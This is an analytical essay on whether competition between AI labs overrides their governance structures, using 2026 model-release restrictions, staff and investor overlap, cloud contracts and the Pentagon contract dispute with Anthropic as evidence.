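That new model, GPT-5.5, came out in late April and allows the closest comparison. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos did so in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. Although the models had similar ability, Anthropic withheld Mythos itself, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with guardrails and restricted only a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber.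 OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the variant mainly refused fewer requests and was not much more capable.

The two companies' stated views of safeguards seem to explain the difference better than their legal forms, which are very similar. When Anthropic expanded access to Mythos, it wrote that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for general release, whereas OpenAI thought its own were sufficient.

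On 9 June, nine weeks after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, and kept the less guarded Mythos 5 for selected users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved on from its view that no existing safeguards were enough. By then its arrangement looked much like OpenAI's. Either better safeguards or the loss of customers to GPT-5.5 could explain the change. But in the April announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic had already said it wanted to release such models widely once it had the safeguards. This slightly favours the first explanation, although Anthropic gave no date and rivalry could have brought the release forward.

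Later in June, a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take both new models offline, which the company disputed (Fortune, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Information compared this to what Anthropic had done with Mythos, but Altman told staff that the government had asked for it. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, and it opened the model to everyone on 9 July. According to a source in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The shared danger was therefore still a common cause, but this time it limited the release by prompting officials to intervene. A simple count of limited releases would group this one with Anthropic's voluntary decision in April.

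Google restricted some models too. In July it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model specialised for finding and fixing software flaws, to governments and trusted partners. Popa and Flynn (2026) explained in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that defenders needed a head start and that attackers could use the same technology. Google announced its much stronger Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, but only cyber defenders could use it at first, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). Thirteen days later Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

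Meta and xAI also released updated models in the week GPT-5.6 came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It isn't clear whether those models were good enough at hacking to raise the same problem, so their release isn't evidence either way.

Kimi K3 completed the same kind of 32-step attack in one of ten attempts when the British and American government institutes that test AI models assessed it. Moonshot later released the model's weights anyway, according to TechInformed, and nobody can take back weights that others have downloaded. Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than Mythos, so Moonshot had less reason for caution, but it still had some.

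A dangerous discovery seems to have made three Western labs with different structures more careful, though in different ways and partly because officials asked. Google, a conventional company, took precautions without a mission-governed structure requiring it to. The similarity between its limited releases and OpenAI's therefore does not show that competition had overridden OpenAI's foundation.

### Where departing staff go

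Zeki Data, a British company, tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In August, Nolan (2026) reported its figures on staff moves in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60%.

Zeki's growth figures may matter more. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, OpenAI's by 97% and DeepMind's by 27%. A team that grows by 152% goes from 100 people to 252 in a year, so at least 60% of them are new. The same calculation gives at least 49% for OpenAI and 21% for DeepMind. A lab where most researchers arrived within the past year, many of them from other labs, is likely to share some habits with its rivals.

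*OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes an earlier report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If people carry practices with them, Anthropic should have picked up more from OpenAI and DeepMind than they picked up from it.

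Zeki's counts rely on public information and may miss people who don't advertise their jobs. They also leave out managers and executives, who are the most likely to decide how long a lab tests a model or when it releases one. A headcount also doesn't measure how much each person knows. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Either may bring more knowledge than a dozen junior engineers, but each would add at most one to a headcount.

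### A test using non-compete clauses

If staff carry a practice from lab to lab, it should spread to the labs they join, and it should arrive later where something delays their move. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they are paid but cannot work for a rival. California law voids nearly all such clauses, while English courts enforce reasonable ones. So people who leave the same company at the same time may start at their next lab months apart, depending on whether they worked in London or California.

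Suppose DeepMind starts a new way of testing models in January and publishes nothing about it. In March, Lab A hires three people from a Californian office, who start at once, and Lab B hires three from London, who have to wait nine months and start in December. If new staff need about three months to get a practice adopted, Lab A should have it by June and Lab B by the following March. Lab C, which hired nobody from DeepMind, should not have it at all. But if the labs worked the practice out from DeepMind's products, all three should adopt it at about the same time. (These numbers are invented.)

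Researchers have already used differences in non-compete law to study job changes. Michigan began to allow non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, and Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that inventors there afterward changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states. To apply this method to AI labs, researchers would need practices whose adoption can be dated, such as a new kind of safety test that appears first in one lab's model reports and later in another's.

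DeepMind's publication rules complicate the test. It introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, so a practice that reaches a rival after six months may have come from a paper or with a former employee. The test would be clearer if it used practices that DeepMind never published and staff with twelve-month clauses. A lab may also hire people because it has already decided to adopt what they know, so the practice would follow the hires even though the decision came first. The delay before new hires can start helps with this problem only if the lab could not have begun without them. DeepMind also presumably uses its longest clauses for the people with the most valuable knowledge, so the delayed leavers differ from the others in more than their start dates.

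### Staff carry values too

People who change labs take their convictions with them as well as their techniques. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. In 2024 the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Legal forms can also spread this way. Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation with Google as an investor, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

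Shared values can make two labs act alike even if neither lab's governance structure has failed. For example, a lab with an independent trust might score 7 for restraint while a conventional lab scores 4. If several safety researchers moved from the first lab to the second and persuaded it to test its models just as carefully, both labs would score 7, as they would if a new law required that testing. But the trust may be the reason the first lab developed those standards, and it might still be needed if that lab's managers wanted to drop them.

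Conversely, if the lab with the trust hires hundreds of engineers used to quick releases, its score may fall to 4. If it hired so fast because of rivalry, competition weakened its restraint indirectly. But if it did so because its research needed more people, the trust lost influence without any pressure from rivals.

Staff moves can also make labs less alike, because people choose where to work partly by their values. If the most cautious people at OpenAI leave for Anthropic, OpenAI becomes less cautious and Anthropic more cautious, but they also take OpenAI's technical knowledge with them. An eight-to-one flow could therefore lead the two labs to train models in more similar ways but differ more in how willing they are to release them.

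## Shared investors and cloud suppliers

Rival labs share investors as well as staff. In June 2026 WIRED analysed data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, and found roughly 90 venture capital firms and other money managers that had backed both Anthropic and OpenAI. They made up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's, according to NDTV, and many had also invested in xAI. By September The New York Times had counted at least 95 shared investors, out of roughly 230 in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic, in an article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*.

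Venture capital firms used to back one company in a new field and avoid investing in its direct competitors. When Sound Ventures, already an investor in OpenAI, wanted to back Anthropic around 2023, it asked both companies' chief executives for permission. In 2024 Sam Altman reportedly gave OpenAI's investors a list of rivals he didn't want them to fund, according to poweredbyai.app's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead*. The labs' need for money seems to have eroded this custom. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* reported that Sequoia and Altimeter, both backers of OpenAI, were expected to join a round in which Anthropic would raise more than $20 billion.

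The number of shared investors is a poor measure of their influence. Some of the 95 bought their shares from employees or earlier investors, and most can own only a tiny fraction of either company. By contrast, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public and had a partner on the board.

### What the big technology companies own and sell

Four technology companies have much larger ties to the labs. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from the lab's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Most of the other percentages are rough estimates from March in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler). The minimum payments come from an amended filing described in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

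| Company | Share of Anthropic | Share of OpenAI | What Anthropic must pay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | about 5% | at least $110 billion |
| Google | 13.4% | none, by Siegler's count | at least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | about 1.3% in March | about 23% | at least $44.9 billion |
| Nvidia | about 2.6% in March | about 4% | no figure in these sources |

Microsoft and Nvidia have since bought more of Anthropic. They joined Google and several chip companies in a $26 billion sale of non-voting shares alongside the public offering. Nvidia and Google each committed $10 billion to the sale, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The New York Times also lists Google as an OpenAI shareholder, which contradicts Siegler. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts 18 ties between Anthropic and the companies that supply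 it, invest in it or host its computers. One of those companies is SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI.

According to Anthropic's S-1, non-voting shares like Amazon's and Google's generally become voting shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon could sell a buyer votes that it can't cast itself. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the directors regardless of how much of the company Microsoft owns.

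An investor can influence a lab without having voting rights. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition agency, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They had obtained contracts and internal documents that outsiders rarely see. The cloud companies had rights to a share of the labs' revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to be the lab's exclusive supplier. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for a lab to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs' technology and business.

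The partnerships no longer look like separate pairs. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, and in February 2026 OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, along with supply agreements with both. OpenAI had already signed large cloud contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon in 2025, and in April 2026 it renegotiated the contract that had made Microsoft nearly the only cloud company allowed to offer its models. Each lab now depends less on any one company, but the sums are far larger. Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The prospectus warns that these companies may put their own needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in.

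### Why a shared owner might want less competition

Economists have a theory that an investor who owns competing companies has less reason to want them to compete hard. If an airline raises its fares and loses passengers to its rivals, an investor who also owns the rivals gets part of the loss back. The theory suggests that an investor in two AI labs should dislike expensive races between them.

How much this matters depends on who controls the company, which the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop built into a formula in 2000. Applied to two labs, it gives the weight *w* that Lab A's managers put on a dollar of Lab B's profit, compared with a dollar of their own:

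*w* = Σ *g*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / Σ *g*ᵢ*a*ᵢ.

For each investor *i*, *a*ᵢ is the investor's share of Lab A's profits, *b*ᵢ is their share of Lab B's profits, and *g*ᵢ is their share of control over Lab A. The sums are over all of Lab A's investors.

In an invented example, a fund owns 20% of both labs, and Lab A's founder owns the other 80% of Lab A and none of Lab B. If control follows ownership, *w* is 0.2 × 0.2 divided by (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 0.06, so Lab A's managers treat a dollar earned by Lab B as worth about six cents. If thousands of small shareholders hold the 80% instead, their terms add almost nothing to the denominator and *w* is almost 1, as if the labs had merged. If the fund's shares have no votes, its *g* is zero and so is *w*. The formula doesn't include the number of shared investors, so *w* could be zero even with 95 of them.

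The best-known evidence for the theory comes from *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), in which José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied fares on American air routes from 2001 to 2014. The same few asset managers were among the largest shareholders of most big airlines. When the economists counted this shared ownership as well as airlines' market shares, the average route's measured concentration rose by about ten times the increase that regulators presumed likely to give merging companies more market power. Fares rose on routes where this measure rose, and the economists estimated that common ownership made tickets 3% to 7% more expensive on the average route. They found a similar pattern using only the ownership changes that resulted from the asset manager BlackRock's purchase of a competitor in 2009, a deal that presumably had nothing to do with any particular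 air route.

Other economists dispute this. The measure combines ownership with each airline's market share on the route, and market shares can move with fares for many reasons. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reported in 2022 that the correlation came entirely from the market shares, not from ownership and control. Pauline Kennedy and three co-authors had earlier used measures that excluded market shares and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. Katharina Lewellen and Michelle Lowry argued that the effects found in studies that relied on asset-manager mergers around 2009 were due to the uneven impact of the financial crisis rather than to ownership.

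Even if Azar and colleagues are right, their result probably doesn't apply well to AI labs. Small shareholders owned most of the airlines' stock, and the formula gives a shared investor the most weight in that case. At the labs, most of the power belongs to founders, a trust or a foundation. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX are listed, index funds will end up with small stakes in nearly every large American lab, as they have in airlines, but founders will still outvote them.

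A study of drug startups seems closer to the case of AI labs. Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor (2023) found that when a venture capital firm had backed two competing startups, it tended to hold back projects at the one that was behind and withhold money from it. The effect was stronger where research cost more. These investors often had a say in what their companies did, and they seem to have used it to avoid paying for the same research twice. If investors in AI labs had similar influence, they would probably question paying for two nearly identical training runs.

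### Why a shared supplier might want more

The need for money and computing power should push labs in the opposite direction. Every lab without a rich parent company has to persuade investors that its revenue will grow fast enough to pay for its chips, and labs usually increase revenue by releasing a new model. Averaged over the length of the contracts, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon alone come to about half a billion dollars a week. Delaying a release for testing doesn't waste all of that money, because the lab can use the chips for research or to serve existing customers, but it has to keep paying at the same rate until the testing ends.

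The cloud companies both own shares in the labs and sell them computing power, and their interests as suppliers may well outweigh their interests as shared owners. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each spend another $10 billion on computing power just to keep level with each other, and neither earns anything extra from it. As a shareholder, Amazon would bear about $1.46 billion of Anthropic's loss and $0.5 billion of OpenAI's. But if both labs rented the capacity from Amazon, and Amazon kept 30% of the price as profit (an invented margin), it would earn $6 billion and come out about $4 billion ahead. An index fund with the same shares but no cloud business would lose $1.96 billion.

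So far the labs' conduct fits the second prediction better. Investor overlap and spending on chips have grown over the same years, and a different lab now takes the lead in model capability every couple of months. Shared owners may have slowed the race somewhat, but any such effect is hard to see. The need for outside money can't fully explain the labs' speed, because Google and Meta have raced too, and they have long paid for AI largely out of advertising profits.

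### When investors defeat a structure

Investor pressure is hard to classify. It reaches several labs at once, as a common cause would, but it can also make a lab do something its governance structure would have prevented, which looks like an override.

Suppose a cloud company will pay Lab A the next $10 billion of an investment only if the lab's annual revenue reaches $20 billion by December. Lab A can't reach that target without releasing a new model, and eight weeks of testing would delay the release until January. Its directors would prefer eight weeks but approve four. If the cloud company would have set the same target for a lab with no rivals, because it wanted a return on its money, this is an override by capital. If it set the target only because it could otherwise have invested in Lab B, rivalry is still responsible, but it affected Lab A through the investor.

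If Lab B has signed the same contract, both labs cut their testing. The contract terms are then a common cause of the two cuts and also an override at Lab A, so the two labels don't exclude each other. The comparison of labs under low and high rivalry can't separate them either. With *K* for the strength of pressure from investors and *e* for how much that pressure changes the effect of the structure, the gap between a mission-governed lab and a conventional one becomes

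*b* + *dR* + *eK*.

The gap closes if either *d* or *e* is negative enough. Rivalry and the need for capital have grown together, so a closing gap would not show which of them caused it.

The remedy depends on whether the override comes from a rival or from capital. If Lab A is only afraid of Lab B, the two could solve the problem by agreeing to test for eight weeks. If the override comes from capital, Lab A would still miss its revenue target after signing that agreement. Solving the problem would then require different financing terms, or a law that Lab A's investors had to plan around.

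OpenAI's restructuring is probably the closest real case. In March 2025 SoftBank disclosed that its planned investment of up to $40 billion could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October. The need for money seems to have led it to abolish its limits on investors' returns, but the foundation kept control. It is less clear that this happened independently of competition, since OpenAI would hardly have needed so much money if nobody else had been buying chips.

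Anthropic looks less exposed at the moment. Mowshowitz calculated from its S-1 that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. An investor who threatened to withhold the next payment would have had little leverage over it that autumn. But its commitments for computing power are several times larger than its savings, so this could change if revenue stopped growing.

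### Evidence that would help

If investors cause the haste, a lab should cut corners while it is raising money and become more careful afterward. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, between a round that valued it at $380 billion in February and one that valued it at $965 billion by early June. This is weak evidence against the idea that investors punish a lab for holding back, because the model's abilities may have impressed them more than the restriction worried them. Labs also tend to raise money just after a success, so a burst of releases before a round may be the reason for the round.

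The wording of contracts would help too, because a payment that depends on revenue gives a lab a reason to hurry, while one that depends on the delivery of chips mostly does not. Anthropic's contracts include both kinds. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have reached them without any effort. By contrast, Anthropic can use the $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom only to pay the rent on Broadcom's chips, and the interest, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt.

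Even the full text of a contract can mislead readers about what an investor wants. Amazon made $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI depend on milestones, reportedly a public offering or a major technical breakthrough. Amazon paid in full that summer before either had happened, according to 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting. It agreed to pay after OpenAI's new contract with Microsoft allowed Amazon to offer OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. Anyone who had read only the milestones would have expected OpenAI to rush towards a public offering, but Amazon apparently cared more about having the models to sell.

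Researchers could compare investors who back only one lab with those who back both. As of June, Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures had invested in OpenAI but not Anthropic, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst had invested in Anthropic but not OpenAI. If common ownership softens competition, these four should push their lab to beat the other, and investors in both should be more willing to see the two slow down together. If all investors mainly want revenue, investors in one lab and investors in both should behave alike. Researchers would need to know what investors ask for in private and account for the size of their stakes. Menlo raised $750 million for a single investment in Anthropic, so it may push harder than a fund with a small holding in each lab simply because it has more to lose.

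Finally, a lab that gains a second cloud supplier can more easily refuse the first one's demands. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's computing contracts first, and the next month OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon. If Microsoft had been pressing OpenAI to release models quickly, OpenAI should have become more careful after October. The new supplier should have made no difference if OpenAI was releasing models quickly because it feared rivals. But a second supplier also brings more chips, which make faster releases possible, and usually another large minimum payment. A fair test would therefore compare how long OpenAI tested models of similar ability before and after the change, and would count only releases whose timing the government had not influenced.

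## Shared government demand and the Pentagon contracts

Governments buy from the labs as well as regulate them, and a large customer, like a large investor, can influence several labs at once. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the four companies would help the American military use AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) in national security work.

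So a company with an independent trust, a company controlled by a nonprofit, part of an ordinary listed company and a private firm run by Elon Musk all took military money on the same day. We can learn very little about override from this, because the Pentagon chose the day. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab had a 90% chance of accepting such an offer, whatever the others did. All four would then accept about 66% of the time (0.9⁴) without any of them reacting to a rival. The Pentagon's offer is a common cause, like the price of beans for the two cafés. The list of winners also leaves out any lab that turned the Pentagon down, so it can't show how many would have refused.

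The contracts also suggest that the similarity came from the buyer. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. All four contracts provide for an exchange of information. The Pentagon could brief the labs on missions and threats, and the labs would advise it on AI strategy, report how their models performed and forecast the risks of later ones. All four also contain the same passage about refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Four rivals are unlikely to have written the same passage separately, so it almost certainly came from the Pentagon.

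There is also little evidence that any lab's structure weighed against signing a Pentagon contract. The military had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, strongly favours using AI to defend democracies.

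Earlier decisions are a better place to look for an override. OpenAI's terms of service banned military use until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban in 2025. Each company had a rule that clearly required restraint and removed it before the July contracts. To find out whether competition was responsible, one would need to know who at each company could have kept the ban, and whether they gave it up because rivals were winning military work.

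Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher interviewed by The Intercept, thinks the contracts cast doubt on the labs' stated values, because labs that claim firm limits on autonomous weapons had already agreed to work on "autonomous systems". But that term can also cover supply drones and programs that sort reports. The contracts show that all four labs were willing to work closely with the military, but they don't show what work each would refuse.

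### Anthropic's refusal and the terms its rivals accepted

Outsiders learned more about that in February 2026. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was negotiating follow-up deals for its classified networks. Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on those networks. Its contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon now insisted that the new deals allow "any lawful use" of the models.

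Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that the law did too little to limit surveillance, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

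The government reacted the next day. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), between 27 February and 3 March President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash* reported that OpenAI signed its own classified deal within hours of the first of these steps.

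OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes". Its weapons clause bars the AI from directing weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. For further protection, OpenAI relied on running its models only in the cloud, on its own safety filters and on staff with security clearances who would monitor the work. It also said the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen the limits.

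After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on 2 March against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The clause covered much of the legal gap that Amodei had complained about. This left the two labs fairly close on surveillance but further apart on weapons, where Anthropic wanted a ban that did not depend on what the law required.

By May the Pentagon had agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, according to the German broadcaster DW: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. Much less is known about most of these agreements. The Commercial Dispatch cited an unnamed source who said that one company's agreement required respect for constitutional rights and human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

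| Lab | Who controls it | Position on all lawful uses | Limits known to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders and a trust | Refused | Wanted contractual bans on both uses |
| OpenAI | A foundation | Accepted on 27 February | Surveillance clause, limited weapons clause, OpenAI's own safety filters |
| Google | Its founders, through Alphabet | Presumably accepted by May | None published |
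| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Presumably accepted by May | None published |

That presumption is based on Amodei's report that the Pentagon would sign only with companies that accepted any lawful use. The Intercept found a fully redacted section on system oversight in OpenAI's amended contract, but no such section in the documents it had for Google or xAI. It was still waiting for those two companies' classified-network contracts, which may include one.

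### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, the government-wide ban, and the order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and called the government's supporting record "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that an over-constrained model might shut down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

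On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

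The two rulings also imply different explanations for the pressure on Anthropic. If the appeals court is right, the Pentagon behaved like a demanding customer, and any supplier with the same limits could have been treated the same way. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, takes this view and argues that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. If Lin is right, the government was punishing one company for what it had said in public. OpenAI's deal fits her account slightly better, since the Pentagon gave OpenAI a clause on purchased data within days of blacklisting Anthropic. But OpenAI had accepted lawful use as the general rule, which may have mattered most to the Pentagon.

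### Why Anthropic answered differently

A company's legal form poorly predicts whether it refused. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most similar structures of the four companies, yet they gave different answers, and OpenAI's was closer to those of the two conventional companies, Google and SpaceX.

Anthropic's trust might still have mattered, since it differs from OpenAI's foundation. But only one of the four labs refused, so anything else unique to Anthropic, including its chief executive, could explain the refusal equally well. Minutes showing that directors chosen by the trust had insisted on the two exceptions would be good evidence that the trust mattered. In his statement, Amodei cited his beliefs about democracy and his judgement of the technology, but mentioned neither the trust nor the company's public benefit purpose.

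The founders' views seem a better explanation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that figure is right, the company had already given up more than the maximum value of its Pentagon contract, though the American government presumably approved of the earlier decision. But founders with such views also tend to set up trusts, so anyone who compared only legal forms would attribute the founders' refusal to the trust.

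Personal relations probably played a part. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that personality differences under Amodei had worsened the conflict, and that Anthropic had since given another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in dealing with the White House. In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic was "back on the right side". The trust had not changed, so it can't explain the improvement. But Lutnick may have been referring to his own department's dispute with Anthropic over the release of new models. A day after Lutnick's remark, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the military still considered the company a risk.

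A lab that earns little from the military also loses less money by refusing it. The contract's $200 million ceiling is less than three days' worth of the minimum payments that Anthropic has since promised Google and Amazon, averaged over those contracts. Anthropic could therefore afford to lose the contract, but the blacklisting threatened a lot of other business, and estimates of that cost depend on who made them and why. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) reassured customers on 5 March that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. In court, Anthropic has claimed billions of dollars in lost business. The appeals court called the risk "relatively contained" when it declined to suspend the designation in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

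Revenue explains the other labs' decisions less well. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising and could have given up a $200 million contract more easily than Anthropic, yet it signed. One possible reason is that the threat of a blacklist is worse for companies that sell the government other things. SpaceX launches military satellites, and Trump had already threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts in the summer of 2025. Testing this properly would require each lab's government revenue, including its parent company's, but none of the four has published comparable figures.

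Who makes the decision can also matter more than a company's legal form. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In the spring of 2026, hundreds of employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified work, as the Miami Herald reported, but Google went ahead with it. Google had the same kind of shares both times but made opposite decisions. Its employees have no formal veto, and their influence seems to have declined. Stronger competition in AI could have caused that decline, but so could layoffs, a change in political mood or the smaller number of people who signed.

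These alternatives make it hard to credit Anthropic's structure with the refusal. But they don't show that competition overrides everything, since Anthropic gave up a customer to its direct rivals and accepted a blacklisting in the middle of a race. In the same week, it loosened another commitment by dropping its pledge to pause development unilaterally.

It is harder to tell whether competition overrode OpenAI's structure. OpenAI wrote that it had originally stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. It then signed a deal hours after the government excluded Anthropic, and Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI may have hurried to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. A company trying to capture a rival's business would have little reason to do that, although OpenAI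 gave up almost nothing by asking. Above all, nobody has produced evidence that the foundation or the directors it appoints would have refused the deal if OpenAI had had no rivals.

### How a second supplier changes the bargain

The Pentagon's demand reached several labs and came from outside their rivalry, so it looks like a common cause. But its potential effect depended on how many of those labs could meet it.

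In an invented example, a defence ministry offers Lab A a contract worth $40 million in profit. Lab A's directors want to limit what the ministry can do with the model, and they would give up as much as $25 million to keep those limits. If no other lab can supply the ministry, and the ministry would rather have a limited model than none, Lab A keeps its limits and earns the full $40 million. If Lab B offers a similar model without limits, Lab A will lose the contract unless it drops its own limits. It drops them, because its directors value the contract without limits at $15 million (40 − 25) and refusing would earn nothing. The ministry wants a model without limits in both cases, and Lab A agrees in the second only because the ministry could use Lab B instead.

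If *v* is the profit from the contract and *m* is the value the directors place on their limits, then a rival supplier makes Lab A drop its limits whenever *m* is less than *v*. If *m* is zero, the structure was inactive. If *m* is between zero and *v*, competition overrode it. If *m* is greater than *v*, the limits survive even with a rival. A lab that valued its limits at $60 million would turn the ministry down, because giving them up for a $40 million profit would leave it $20 million worse off.

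A government can also blacklist a lab that refuses, which costs the lab *p* on top of the lost contract. The lab then gives way whenever *m* is less than *v* + *p*. With *p* at $30 million, even the lab that valued its limits at $60 million would accept. This pressure comes from the state and could work on a lab with no rivals. In practice, the threat is much more believable when there are rivals, because blacklisting an irreplaceable supplier would hurt the ministry too. Amodei pointed out this weakness in the Pentagon's position in February. The Pentagon was threatening both to label Anthropic a security risk and to force it to remove the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

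The Pentagon then began making Anthropic replaceable. Michael told CNBC that relying on one company would have been irresponsible, and linked this to discovering that the one partner did not want to work on the Pentagon's terms. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post on the blog thezvi, says that before the dispute OpenAI had been happy to leave the burden of classified work to Anthropic. Within about nine weeks of Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon went from relying largely on Claude to having agreements with seven other companies.

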